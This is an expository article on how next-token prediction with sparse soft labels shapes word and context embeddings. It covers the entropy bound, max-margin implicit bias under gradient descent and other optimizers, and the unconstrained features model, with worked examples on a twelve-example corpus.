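# How next-token prediction with sparse soft labels shapes the geometry of word and context representations

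## Next-token prediction as classification with sparse soft labels

Developers train large language models through next-token prediction, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The training data contain no labels for meaning, grammar or similarity between words. Yet trained models represent words and passages as vectors (lists of numbers) that form sensible groups. The vectors for verbs tend to point in similar directions, as do those for sentence openings that call for the same sort of continuation.

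The distributional hypothesis, which goes back to Zellig Harris in 1954, holds that the contexts where a word occurs reflect its meaning. In 2024, Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia began a line of theory that tries to make this link exact. It uses a training corpus to derive the angles between vectors that a large enough model should reach after long enough training. The derivation depends mostly on which tokens ever follow each context, and very little on how often they do.

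### From text to a training loss

A token is a unit of text, usually a word or a fragment of one, and the vocabulary is the list of V tokens the model can handle. A context is the sequence of tokens before the one the model predicts. The network, whatever its design, turns a context into a vector h of d numbers, called the context embedding. Its output layer is a matrix W with V rows and d columns, and each row w is the word embedding of one token.

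The model scores a token by taking the dot product w·h, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. This score, called the token's logit, is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, and negative when they point in opposing directions. If H is the matrix with one column h per context, the product L = WH contains every logit.

The softmax function then turns the logits ℓ of one context into probabilities q:

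q(z) = exp(ℓ(z)) / Σ exp(ℓ(v)), where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit of a context leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the ratio q(z)/q(z′) equals exp(ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)).

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q(next token) over all n pairs of context and next token in the corpus. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The loss for a pair is 0.693 nats if the model gives the true token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if the probability is 0.01.

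### One label per distinct context

Written this way, the task resembles ordinary classification, such as labeling images that each have one correct category, but Thrampoulidis (2024) argues in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* that the data differ. Contexts of finite length from a finite vocabulary recur, and different tokens follow the same context. In a corpus, "She is excellent at her role as a" may be followed by "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", but never by "run" or "and".

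His remedy is to collect the repeats. Among the n training pairs there are m distinct contexts, with m no larger than n. For the distinct context number j, let πⱼ be its share of all n pairs, and let pⱼ(z) be the fraction of its occurrences after which token z came next. The vector pⱼ is the context's soft label, "soft" because it spreads its weight over several tokens where an ordinary label picks one. The loss becomes

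loss = − Σ πⱼ Σ pⱼ(z) log qⱼ(z),

with the outer sum over distinct contexts and the inner one over tokens. Nothing in this step is an approximation. It is the same sum in a different order, and Thrampoulidis himself credits language modelling since Claude Shannon's early work with the idea of treating distinct contexts this way.

The step also applies to full training, in which a model predicts the token at every position of a text, not just the last. Each prefix of a sentence, such as "the", "the cat" or "the cat sat", is then a separate context, and the sum includes all of them.

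A drawback of regrouping is that it reduces each context to an index j with a label attached. "The cat sat on the" and "a cat sat on the" are then related only through the tokens that follow them. A real network computes its representations from the words, so it will surely treat the two alike to some degree. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, acknowledge that this assumption may prove brittle for sequences of variable length, and most of their experiments use contexts of one fixed length.

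### A corpus of twelve examples

For example, suppose a tiny corpus has a vocabulary of four tokens: mat, sofa, ran and slept. (The example leaves out the words inside the contexts, which a real vocabulary would include.) Three distinct contexts occur four times each, so n = 12, m = 3 and every πⱼ is 1/3.

- Context A is "the cat sat on the". Mat follows it three times and sofa once.
- Context B is "she lay on the". Mat follows it once and sofa three times.
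- Context C is "then the dog". Ran follows it twice and slept twice.

The soft labels are the columns of the frequency matrix P, which has V rows and m columns. The support matrix S has the same shape, with a 1 wherever P is positive and a 0 elsewhere.

| Token | P: A | P: B | P: C | S: A | S: B | S: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sofa | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
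| ran | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| slept | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The support set of a context consists of the tokens that follow it at least once. These are its in-support tokens, and all others are off-support. A and B have the same support set, {mat, sofa}, but the frequencies of the two tokens are reversed, so the columns for A and B are identical in S but different in P.

A soft label is sparse when most of its entries are zero. The columns here are only mildly sparse, with half their entries zero. In language, the support set is usually a small fraction of the vocabulary. For one experiment, Zhao and colleagues curated a small dataset from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The dataset has a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 3,050 training pairs, with roughly 400 distinct contexts. Each context therefore occurs between seven and eight times on average, and it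 can't have more distinct next tokens than occurrences.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) point out in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* that the zeros in the matrix S have two sources. Some tokens cannot follow a given context; for example, "run" does not fit after "her role as a". Other tokens, as might happen with "plumber", could follow the context but never did in this corpus. S has the same 0 for both. This matters for interpreting the theory because a larger sample of the same language would turn some zeros into ones and leave others unchanged.

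These zeros caused problems for older language models based on tables of counts, so their builders usually removed them by smoothing, which gives a little probability to combinations missing from the corpus. Thrampoulidis keeps the zeros and claims that they determine how the parameters behave late in training. Researchers already used soft labels elsewhere in machine learning, for example when they averaged the votes of several human annotators or trained a small model on the output probabilities of a large one.

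### The entropy lower bound

How low can the loss go? For a single context, write log qⱼ(z) as log pⱼ(z) minus log(pⱼ(z)/qⱼ(z)). The loss then splits into two sums:

loss = − Σ πⱼ Σ pⱼ(z) log pⱼ(z) + Σ πⱼ Σ pⱼ(z) log(pⱼ(z)/qⱼ(z)),

where the inner sums need only the in-support tokens, because a token with pⱼ(z) = 0 contributes nothing.

The left-hand sum is the empirical entropy of the next token given the context. It contains no q and depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The inner part of the other sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from pⱼ to qⱼ, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The loss equals the entropy plus the average KL divergence, so it can never fall below the entropy, which is therefore called the entropy lower bound.

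In the small corpus, context A contributes −(3/4) log(3/4) − (1/4) log(1/4) = 0.562 nats. B contributes the same, with the two terms in the other order, and C contributes log 2 = 0.693 nats. The average is about 0.606 nats.

A model that gives all four tokens probability 1/4 in every context has a loss of log 4 = 1.386, which is 0.780 above the bound. A model that has the correct support sets but ignores frequencies, splitting its probability evenly between the two in-support tokens of each context, has a loss of 0.693. This is still 0.087 above the bound, and only the correct 3-to-1 ratios can close that gap. In this corpus, then, most of the improvement comes from identifying the possible tokens, though that share depends entirely on the numbers in the example.

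The bound generally falls as the context gets longer. More preceding text leaves less doubt about what comes next, support sets shrink, and an inequality of Shannon's implies that the entropy cannot rise with added context.

### Why the weights must grow without limit

The loss reaches its lower bound, the entropy, only if the model matches every soft label exactly, including the zeros. Softmax never assigns a token zero probability, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive. As Thrampoulidis notes, the loss therefore stays strictly above the entropy for any finite weights.

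The loss can still get arbitrarily close to the bound. Suppose a model gives each in-support token the logit log pⱼ(z) and each off-support token the logit −R, with R > 0. In context A, the exponentials of the four logits are 3/4, 1/4, exp(−R) and exp(−R), which add up to 1 + 2 exp(−R). Dividing by this sum keeps the in-support probabilities in their 3-to-1 ratio but makes them too small, and the KL divergence is log(1 + 2 exp(−R)). The same holds in B and C, since each has two off-support tokens. The loss is 0.240 above the bound at R = 2, 0.013 above at R = 5, and less than 0.0001 above at R = 10, and it reaches the bound only in the limit R → ∞.

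A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so differences between logits can grow without bound only if the lengths of some word or context embeddings do too. But the difference between the logits of mat and sofa must converge to log 3 (about 1.10) in context A and to about −1.10 in B, and the difference between ran and slept must converge to 0 in C. The same column of logits therefore contains some differences that converge to finite values and others that grow without bound.

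One-hot labels and fully dense labels both lack this mixture. A one-hot label puts all its weight on a single token. If every label is one-hot, the entropy is zero, there are no frequencies to match, and a model lowers its loss just by raising the correct token's logit further above the rest. This is the usual setting for image classification and for neural collapse, the convergence of a trained classifier's last-layer representations to a geometry that the labels alone determine. With fully dense labels, every token has positive frequency after every context. The finite logits log pⱼ(z) then reach the bound exactly, provided the model can produce them, and no logit needs to diverge.

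How much real training data falls in between is not entirely settled. Thrampoulidis (2024) considered a corpus with only one-hot labels essentially improbable in practice, whereas *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) treats one-hot labels as the predominant case in modern training, because long contexts hardly ever recur.

### Describing a geometry with matrices

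The theory's claims about directions use a few concepts from linear algebra, all of which the small corpus can illustrate.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Columns A and B of P have a dot product of 3/16 + 3/16 = 0.375, and each has a squared length of 0.625, so their cosine similarity is 0.6. In S, the same two columns are identical, so their similarity is 1. Column C is perpendicular to A and B in both matrices.

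A Gram matrix contains the dot products between all pairs of vectors in a set. The Gram matrix is HᵀH for the context embeddings and WWᵀ for the word embeddings, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For example, the entry of HᵀH in row i, column j is the dot product of the embeddings of contexts i and j. Gram matrices are a natural way to describe geometry because they do not depend on the coordinate axes. Rotating all the embeddings together changes the numbers in W and H but preserves all lengths and angles, so both Gram matrices stay the same.

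The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its columns span. S has three columns but rank 2, since two of them are identical. P has rank 3. The logit matrix L = WH has rank at most d, because every column of L is a combination of the d columns of W.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into layers, each consisting of one pattern over the rows, one pattern over the columns and a strength called a singular value. The patterns have length one, and different layers are perpendicular to one another. The rank equals the number of layers with a nonzero strength. For S there are two:

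- strength 2, with equal weight on mat and sofa over the rows, and on A and B over the columns;
- strength √2 ≈ 1.41, with equal weight on ran and slept over the rows, and on C alone over the columns.

The two patterns in the decomposition correspond to "things to lie on" and "things a dog did", but only in the sense that the tokens in each group share their contexts. P contains the same two patterns, with strengths 1 and 0.71, and a third, with strength 0.5, that contrasts mat with sofa and A with B. This third pattern, which is absent from S, accounts for the whole difference between the 3-to-1 and 1-to-3 frequencies.

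The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41 for S. Among matrices with the same Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), the nuclear norm is larger for those that spread their strength over several singular values than for those with only one nonzero singular value. For example, a matrix with singular values 2 and 0 and a matrix with singular values √2 and √2 both have Euclidean norm 2, but their nuclear norms are 2 and about 2.83. Keeping the nuclear norm small therefore tends to favour low-rank matrices.

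### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends on the embeddings only through the logits, and very different embeddings can produce the same logits. For example, the context embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate of both by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every word embedding by 10 leaves every dot product between a word embedding and a context embedding unchanged, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. But the context embeddings are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. If a network can produce either pair, a low loss is not evidence for one angle over the other.

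Something else has to select the geometry, and the candidate is the optimizer. Implicit bias is the tendency of an optimizer to arrive at particular solutions among many that fit the training data equally well, even though no term in the loss favors them. For example, gradient descent can minimize (x + y − 2)² by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction of steepest decrease. Every point on the line x + y = 2 is a perfect solution. But from the starting point (0, 0), all steps go along the diagonal, so the method ends at (1, 1), the solution closest to the origin. This bias toward short solutions comes from both the way gradient descent moves and where it starts.

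With cross-entropy, there may be no finite solution. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyzed the simplest such case, a linear classifier with two categories that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. The weights grow forever, but the researchers proved that the direction of the weights converges to the one that gives the boundary the widest possible margin from the nearest training examples.

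The convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the loss has shrunk in proportion to 1/t, but the distance to the limiting direction typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Going from ten thousand steps to a million makes the loss about a hundred times smaller but reduces the distance by only a third. Soudry and colleagues also stress that the bias depends on the optimizer and that an adaptive method such as Adam can change it. The result therefore may not apply to language models, whose developers more often use Adam than plain gradient descent.

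Such a theory describes a limit, and real models may be far from it. Zhao and colleagues state that the training loss of the leading language models of 2024 did not reach the entropy bound. It is still a well-defined problem to determine which directions the embeddings take as they grow longer and the loss approaches its bound.

The embeddings of contexts A and B might keep some angle between them, as the columns of P do, or they might point in the same direction, as the columns of S do. Identical embeddings would give identical predictions, and the best a model could then do is predict even odds on mat and sofa, which leaves its loss at 0.693 instead of 0.606. So if the directions do merge, the vectors must still differ in some other way that encodes the 3-to-1 and 1-to-3 frequencies.

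## Separability and margin when context embeddings are fixed

Thrampoulidis first fixes the context embeddings and trains only the output matrix W, whose rows are the word embeddings. Each logit is then a linear function of the weights and the loss is convex, so gradient descent with small steps always brings the loss down towards the lowest level that the embeddings allow. Soudry and colleagues had studied ordinary classification in the same way, with fixed inputs and a single layer of trainable weights.

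This version shows when the loss can approach the entropy bound and in which direction the word embeddings grow as it does. It can't explain the angle between contexts A and B, because the context embeddings are fixed.

### Two conditions for approaching the entropy bound

The loss approaches the entropy when, in every context, the predicted probabilities of the in-support tokens approach their observed frequencies and those of the off-support tokens approach zero. Thrampoulidis turns each requirement into a condition on the training data, which consists of the embeddings and their soft labels.

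The data are compatible if some matrix W satisfies

(w(z) − w(z′))·hⱼ = log(pⱼ(z)/pⱼ(z′))

for every context j and every two in-support tokens z and z′, where w(z) is the word embedding of z. The right-hand side is the log-odds of the two tokens. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, so these equations give the in-support tokens the right ratios. A context with k in-support tokens contributes k − 1 independent equations, because the differences from one reference token determine all the others.

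The data are separable if some matrix W, usually a different one, satisfies

(w(z) − w(z′))·hⱼ = 0 for any two in-support tokens z and z′,

(w(z) − w(v))·hⱼ ≥ 1 for any in-support token z and off-support token v.

All in-support logits of a context are then equal, and every off-support logit is at least 1 lower. The number 1 only sets the scale, because doubling W doubles every gap.

Scaling up a separating matrix removes the off-support tokens. Multiply it by γ > 0, and every gap is at least γ. The denominator of the softmax contains the exponential of every logit, including that of some in-support token z, so the probability of an off-support token v satisfies

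q(v) ≤ exp(ℓ(v))/exp(ℓ(z)) = exp(−(ℓ(z) − ℓ(v))) ≤ exp(−γ).

The bound is 0.0067 at γ = 5 and 0.000045 at γ = 10. Adding the matrix from the compatibility condition gives the in-support tokens the correct log-odds. These stay correct however large γ becomes, because the separating matrix contributes the same amount to every in-support logit of a context. The added matrix changes the bound on the off-support tokens only by a factor that does not depend on γ, so the loss of the summed matrix tends to the entropy as γ → ∞. Both conditions are necessary, because if either fails, the loss levels off above the entropy.

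### Testing the conditions on the twelve examples

In the small corpus, mat and sofa follow contexts A and B in reversed proportions, and ran and slept follow C equally often. Suppose the context embeddings are two-dimensional, with A at (1, 1), B at (1, −1) and C at (−1, 0). Both conditions then hold, and the table gives a matrix for each condition.

| Token | Matrix F, for compatibility | Matrix M, for separability |
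|---|---|---|
| mat | (0, 0.549) | (0.5, 0) |
| sofa | (0, −0.549) | (0.5, 0) |
| ran | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| slept | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |

Under F, the logit of mat is log 3 (about 1.099) higher than that of sofa in context A and lower by the same amount in B. In C, ran and slept have equal logits. Under M, the in-support logits are 0.5 and the off-support logits are −0.5 in all three contexts. The first coordinate separates words for things to lie on from words for things a dog did, and the second encodes the 3-to-1 ratios.

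Other embeddings break one condition or the other. Compatibility fails if A and B have the same embedding, because any W then gives them the same logits, but the difference between the mat and sofa logits has to be log 3 in one context and −log 3 in the other. It also fails if B's vector is longer than A's but points the same way, because the difference would still have the same sign in both contexts.

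Separability still holds in this case. If we treat A and B as a single context, mat and sofa follow it equally often. This merged corpus satisfies both conditions, so the loss levels off at the merged corpus's entropy of 0.693 nats, which is the loss of a model that gives each word probability 1/2.

If the embeddings of A and C point in the same direction, separability fails instead. A requires mat to have a higher logit than ran, and C requires the opposite, but the two embeddings differ only by a positive scale factor, so the logit difference has the same sign in both contexts. Compatibility can still hold because it never compares an in-support token with an off-support one. Separability also fails if B's embedding points exactly opposite to A's. Reversing the embedding changes the logit difference of log 3 to −log 3, as compatibility requires, but it also makes mat's logit lower than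 ran's.

Context embeddings that nearly coincide can still produce the required log-odds, but they need much larger word vectors. If A is at (1, 0.01) and B at (1, −0.01), the second coordinate of mat in F has to be 54.9 instead of 0.549 to produce the same log-odds.

Both conditions hold for any soft labels if the context embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. W can then produce any logit matrix, including one with the right log-odds and one with the required gaps. Thrampoulidis states the result for d > m and a full-rank matrix H, in which case infinitely many choices of W satisfy each condition. But m independent vectors need at least m dimensions. The small TinyStories dataset of Zhao and colleagues has roughly 400 distinct contexts, so it would need an embedding dimension of about 400. In full training, every prefix of every text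 counts as a context, so a large corpus has billions of them, while the embeddings of large language models have thousands of dimensions.

The conditions can hold without linear independence, as the two-dimensional example with three contexts shows. The smallest embedding dimension that works depends on where the embeddings lie and on the support sets, and Thrampoulidis leaves the exact threshold open. For ordinary classification into two categories, he cites Thomas Cover's 1965 result that the threshold for points in general position is one dimension for every two points. Training a real model can also move the context embeddings, which are fixed here, to positions where the conditions hold.

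### The margin and the ordinary support vector machine

When the data are separable, many matrices separate them. In the example, any vector (−a, b) with a ≥ 0.5 and |b| ≤ a − 0.5 could replace (−0.5, 0) as the embedding of both ran and slept. Thrampoulidis selects the matrix M that minimizes the squared Euclidean norm of W subject to the separability constraints. This minimization is the max-margin problem for next-token prediction. Its objective is strictly convex and its constraints are linear, so it has exactly one solution.

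An equivalent problem is to maximize the NTP margin over all matrices of norm 1 that give the in-support tokens of each context equal logits. The NTP margin is the smallest gap, over all contexts, between an in-support and an off-support logit. The solution is M divided by its norm, and the largest margin is 1 divided by the norm of M. The M in the table has norm 1, so the largest margin in that example is 1.

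The max-margin problem extends the multiclass support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier for examples that each have one correct category. The SVM also minimizes the Euclidean norm of W, and it requires

w(y)·x ≥ w(k)·x + 1

for each example x with correct category y and every other category k. The inequality between in-support and off-support tokens has the same form, but with several correct categories per context, each of which must beat every off-support token by 1.

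The equality constraints have no counterpart in the SVM. On the twelve examples, an ordinary SVM would require mat's logit to exceed sofa's by at least 1 in context A, because three examples end in mat, and sofa's to exceed mat's by at least 1, because the fourth ends in sofa. No matrix can satisfy both constraints. The max-margin problem instead requires the two logits to be equal, and a separate, finite matrix captures the 3:1 ratio between the tokens' probabilities. Neither problem directly constrains two off-support tokens relative to each other, only relative to the in-support tokens. If every context has a single in-support token, the equalities disappear and the two problems coincide.

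M depends only on the context embeddings and the support sets, not on token frequencies or how often each context occurs. Two tokens that follow exactly the same contexts have the same row in M, because swapping their rows would give another solution with the same norm, and the solution is unique. This is why mat and sofa share a row in the table even though A strongly favors one and B the other. When the context embeddings are also trained, the same constraints apply to the logits, but the nuclear norm of the logit matrix replaces the Euclidean norm of W.

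### Where gradient descent goes

The equalities suggest splitting W into two parts. For a context j and two of its in-support tokens z and z′, let A be the matrix with hⱼ in the row for z, −hⱼ in the row for z′ and zeros elsewhere. The inner product of W and A, which is the sum of their entrywise products, equals the logit of z minus the logit of z′. The matrices of this form, over all contexts and pairs of in-support tokens, span the data subspace. Its orthogonal complement contains the matrices whose inner product with each of them is zero, so these matrices give the in-support tokens of each context equal logits.

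Any W is the sum of one part in the data subspace and one in its complement. The first part alone determines the log-odds of the in-support tokens. If the data are compatible, exactly one matrix in the data subspace, F, gives the correct log-odds. M always lies in the complement. In the example, W has eight entries, the data subspace has three dimensions (one for each equality) and its complement has five.

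Thrampoulidis's main theorem assumes that the data are compatible and separable, and that gradient descent uses the full dataset at each step with a small constant step size. From any starting point, three things then happen as the number of steps goes to infinity:

- the loss converges to the entropy, and the norm of W grows without bound;
- the part of W in the data subspace converges to F;
- the direction of W converges to the direction of M.

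W therefore comes to approximate F plus an ever larger multiple of M. F still encodes the frequencies, but they affect the direction of W less and less, because F stays fixed while the multiple of M grows.

He proves the same limits for the regularization path. For each bound B, he takes the matrix with the lowest loss among those of norm at most B, then lets B grow. For a convex loss, penalizing squared weights and shrinking the penalty to zero gives the same solutions.

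The proof for the regularization path compares two matrices of norm B: the actual minimizer, and F + RM with R chosen so that its norm is B. The loss of F + RM exceeds the entropy by at most C exp(−R), for a constant C. Suppose the minimizer's direction stays away from that of M however large B becomes. Subtracting F from the minimizer and shrinking the remainder to the norm of M then gives a matrix other than M. Only M satisfies all the separability constraints at that norm, so this matrix must violate at least one of them by some fixed amount δ.

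If it violates an equality, the gap between two in-support logits is off by an amount proportional to R, and the loss rises far above the entropy. If it violates an inequality, some off-support token is only about (1 − δ)R below an in-support one, and the excess loss is at least of the order of exp(−(1 − δ)R). With δ = 0.1, for example, this exponential is about 150 times exp(−R) at R = 50 and 22,000 times at R = 100, so the ratio eventually exceeds any constant. In both cases, the excess loss is larger than C exp(−R) once R is large enough. The supposed minimizer would then have a higher loss than F + RM, which is a contradiction.

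For gradient descent, Thrampoulidis first uses standard convex analysis to show that the part in the data subspace converges to F. He then compares each iterate with a matrix that has the same part in the data subspace. This matrix's part in the complement points along M and is longer than the iterate's by a small fixed percentage. However small that percentage, the matrix has a loss no higher than the iterate's late enough in training. Because the loss is convex, each step therefore makes nearly as much progress along M as along the iterate's own direction in the complement. As the steps add up, the effect of the starting point becomes negligible. Ji, Dudík and colleagues used the final part of this argument in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020).

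### How fast the two parts converge

The theorems describe limits and give no rates. They also allow a remainder in the complement to keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than W. Soudry and colleagues proved a sharper result for one-hot labels. For almost all separable datasets, the weights after t steps equal log t times the SVM solution plus a remainder that stays bounded.

A closer precedent is *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018), which studies two-category data that split into a subset a linear boundary can separate and a remainder in which the categories overlap. Gradient descent follows a ray, which is the sum of a finite offset that is optimal for the overlapping data and a growing multiple of the max-margin direction for the separable subset.

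The sparse soft labels of next-token prediction split comparisons between tokens in a similar way. In context A, "mat" is the next token three times and "sofa" once, so no matrix can give the observed token the higher logit every time, and the best logits are a compromise. "Ran" never follows context A, so widening the gap between the logits of "mat" and "ran" always lowers the loss. Thrampoulidis builds on the proofs of Ji and Telgarsky but points out that his theorems do not follow from theirs, since his labels are neither binary nor one-hot.

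Ji and Telgarsky show that, with step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the squared distance to the finite offset is at most of order (log t)²/√t, while the bound for the direction is of order log log t/log t. The offset therefore converges much faster than the direction.

The two-dimensional example behaves the same way. When W starts at zero and the step size is 1, the example's symmetry keeps W equal to a multiple of F plus a multiple of M. The coefficient of F is close to 1 within a few dozen steps, and the coefficient of M is roughly log(0.91t) after t steps. The loss then exceeds the entropy by about 1/t.

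Even in this four-token problem, the model fits the frequencies long before the directions converge. After 10,000 steps, the excess loss is 0.0001 and the difference between mat and sofa in context A matches log 3 to three decimal places, but the angle between W and M is still 4.9 degrees. After a million steps, the excess loss is a hundred times smaller and the angle is 3.2 degrees. The word embeddings of mat and sofa become parallel in the limit, but at 10,000 steps their cosine similarity is 0.97.

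### Numerical checks and other optimizers

Thrampoulidis tested the theorem on synthetic data. His main experiment used 5,000 training pairs over a vocabulary of 10 tokens, with 50 distinct contexts embedded at random in 60 dimensions. Each context had 6 possible next tokens, and the support sets and frequencies were chosen at random. The entropy was about 1.445 nats. He ran gradient descent for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.5. The loss converged to the entropy, the norm of W kept growing, W aligned with M, and its component in the data subspace converged to F. He also measured the alignment after subtracting F from W, which removes the finite component that slows convergence in direction.

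This agrees with the theorem, but the data were bound to satisfy both conditions because the embeddings had more dimensions than there were contexts. The experiment does not test whether natural-language data would satisfy them.

A smaller example has three contexts in two dimensions and a vocabulary of five words, three of which can follow each context. One word follows only context A, and its row in M points almost exactly along A's embedding. Each of the other four words follows two contexts, and its row lies between the embeddings of those two. The wider the angle between the two contexts, the longer the row must be to keep the required gap in both. Two of the words follow the same pair of contexts and differ only in their frequencies, which appear in F but not in M. A word's embedding points towards the contexts where the word can occur, which begins to connect the theory to meaning,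 although the calculation takes the positions of those contexts as given.

On the larger dataset, Thrampoulidis also tried Adam and normalized gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length so that the steps do not shrink as the loss flattens out. With a learning rate of 0.01, both approached the same limits as gradient descent but faster, and Adam was slightly faster than normalized gradient descent. Theory for one-hot labels predicts a large speedup from normalizing. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) gives the known rates at which the gap between the current and the best margin shrinks, which are 1/log t for gradient descent and 1/t for the normalized version.

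The result for Adam is harder to interpret, because Soudry and colleagues found the opposite. They trained a linear classifier with Adam for two million epochs on a small two-dimensional dataset, and its weights did not converge to the Euclidean max-margin direction. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient plus a small constant that prevents division by zero, and this constant may explain the difference. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, on separable one-hot data Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction if the constant is positive and fixed. Without the constant, it reaches the largest margin relative to the max norm, which measures a set of weights by its largest entry.

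Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant in Adam's denominator, Adam divides every step by nearly the same number and moves like gradient descent. Before that, it scales each weight's step separately. A finite run may end in either regime, and Thrampoulidis does not list the constant among his settings. His experiment therefore shows that Adam can share gradient descent's bias on sparse soft labels, but I don't read it as evidence that Adam does so in general.

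The margin also depends on the norm used to measure the size of W, and the relevant norm varies with the optimizer. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) defines the margin for one-hot labels under families of norms. Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, sets all nonzero singular values of each update to 1, and its natural norm is the spectral norm, the largest singular value. In *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a case with fixed, perpendicular embeddings of equal length and one next token per context. They proved that W has the best possible spectral margin from the first update onwards. Their data are so symmetric that the Euclidean max-margin matrix has the same direction, so the case does not show how much the word embeddings can differ between the two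 norms. Thrampoulidis leaves the bias of Adam and other adaptive optimizers under sparse soft labels as an open problem.

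## Treating context embeddings as free variables

As long as the context embeddings are fixed, the angle between contexts A and B is an input to the theory. To derive it instead, Zhao and colleagues let training choose both matrices. A real network computes its context embeddings through many layers, which are hard to analyze. The researchers therefore drop the layers and treat every entry of H as a number that the optimizer can set freely. This is the unconstrained features model, where "features" is another word for last-layer representations. Its objective is

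loss(WH) + (λ/2)‖W‖² + (λ/2)‖H‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

The model comes from research on neural collapse. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) gives a version in which H has one column per training example instead of one per distinct context.

The penalty removes much of the freedom that the loss leaves. Stretching a coordinate in H and shrinking it in W to match does not change the loss, but it usually changes the penalty. Rotating all the embeddings together changes neither the loss nor the penalty.

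### From two matrices to one

The loss depends only on the logit matrix L = WH. We can therefore find the smallest-norm embeddings that produce a given L, and then search over L alone.

With single numbers this is easy. If w·h has to equal 4, the cost ½w² + ½h² is 8.5 for w = 4 and h = 1, but only 4 for w = h = 2. The lowest cost is always the absolute value of the product. For matrices, it is the nuclear norm:

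‖L‖\* = the minimum of ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖² over all W and H with WH = L.

To see why, write the singular value decomposition as L = UΣQᵀ. The columns of U are the patterns over tokens, the columns of Q are the patterns over contexts, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of the r nonzero singular values. Setting W = UΣ^½ and H = Σ^½Qᵀ gives WH = L. Because each pattern has length one, both squared norms equal the sum of the singular values, so the penalty is ‖L‖\*. If d is larger than r, the remaining d − r coordinates are zero.

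No other pair with product L has a smaller value of ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖². For any W and H with product L, the nuclear norm equals the trace of UᵀWHQ, which is the inner product of UᵀW and (HQ)ᵀ. An inner product is at most half the sum of the two squared norms, and multiplying by Uᵀ or Q cannot increase a matrix's norm. So ‖L‖\* is at most ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖².

The original problem is therefore equivalent to minimizing

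loss(L) + λ‖L‖\* over all matrices L of rank at most d.

The two inequalities become equalities only if WWᵀ = UΣUᵀ and HᵀH = QΣQᵀ. L therefore determines both Gram matrices, and with them every length and angle within each set of embeddings, leaving only a common rotation of the two sets free. Unequal penalties on W and H would lengthen the embeddings in one matrix and shorten those in the other without changing any angle.

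For the corpus of twelve examples, symmetry reduces the problem to three unknowns. If λ is above 0.289, the best logits are all zero. When λ is between 1/6 and 0.289, L has a single pattern, which contrasts mat, sofa, A and B with ran, slept and C, and the model assigns mat and sofa equal probability. A second pattern, which contrasts mat with sofa and A with B, appears only when λ falls below 1/6. The nuclear norm favors low rank because it keeps a singular value at exactly zero until raising it would lower the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

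At λ = 0.01 the embeddings, up to rotation, are:

| Word | Embedding | Context | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1.31, 0.72) | A | (1.50, 0.72) |
| sofa | (1.31, −0.72) | B | (1.50, −0.72) |
| ran | (−1.31, 0) | C | (−1.54, 0) |
| slept | (−1.31, 0) | | |

After context A, mat is 2.83 times as likely as sofa, close to the observed ratio of 3, and the off-support tokens together get just under 2 percent of the probability. The cosine similarity of A and B is 0.62, and this time the corpus and the penalty determine it. Zhao and colleagues prove theorems about the limit of such solutions as λ shrinks to zero. How well these theorems apply to real language models depends on four premises.

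### Can a network put any context anywhere?

Regrouping the corpus already reduced each context to an index with a label, and free embeddings don't depend on the context's words either. The optimizer can therefore put two nearly identical contexts on opposite sides of the space if different tokens follow them. In a real network, an update that moves one of these embeddings usually moves the other.

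The premise is exactly true, however, when the context is only the previous word and the model looks up that word's vector in a table, because every entry of the table is a free variable. Zhao and colleagues point out that word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, has this form when it predicts a word from the one before it. For longer contexts, they assume that the network is expressive enough to approximate any placement of the context vectors.

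The researchers' own experiments suggest limits to treating context embeddings as free variables. They trained an 8-layer transformer on 200 stories from TinyStories, one character at a time, with contexts of 1 to 16 characters. At a coarse scale, the angles between context embeddings followed the overlap of the contexts' support sets. But contexts with the same ending had strongly similar embeddings on average, even when their support sets did not match. The researchers leave open whether this happened because the network lacked capacity or because the optimization got stuck.

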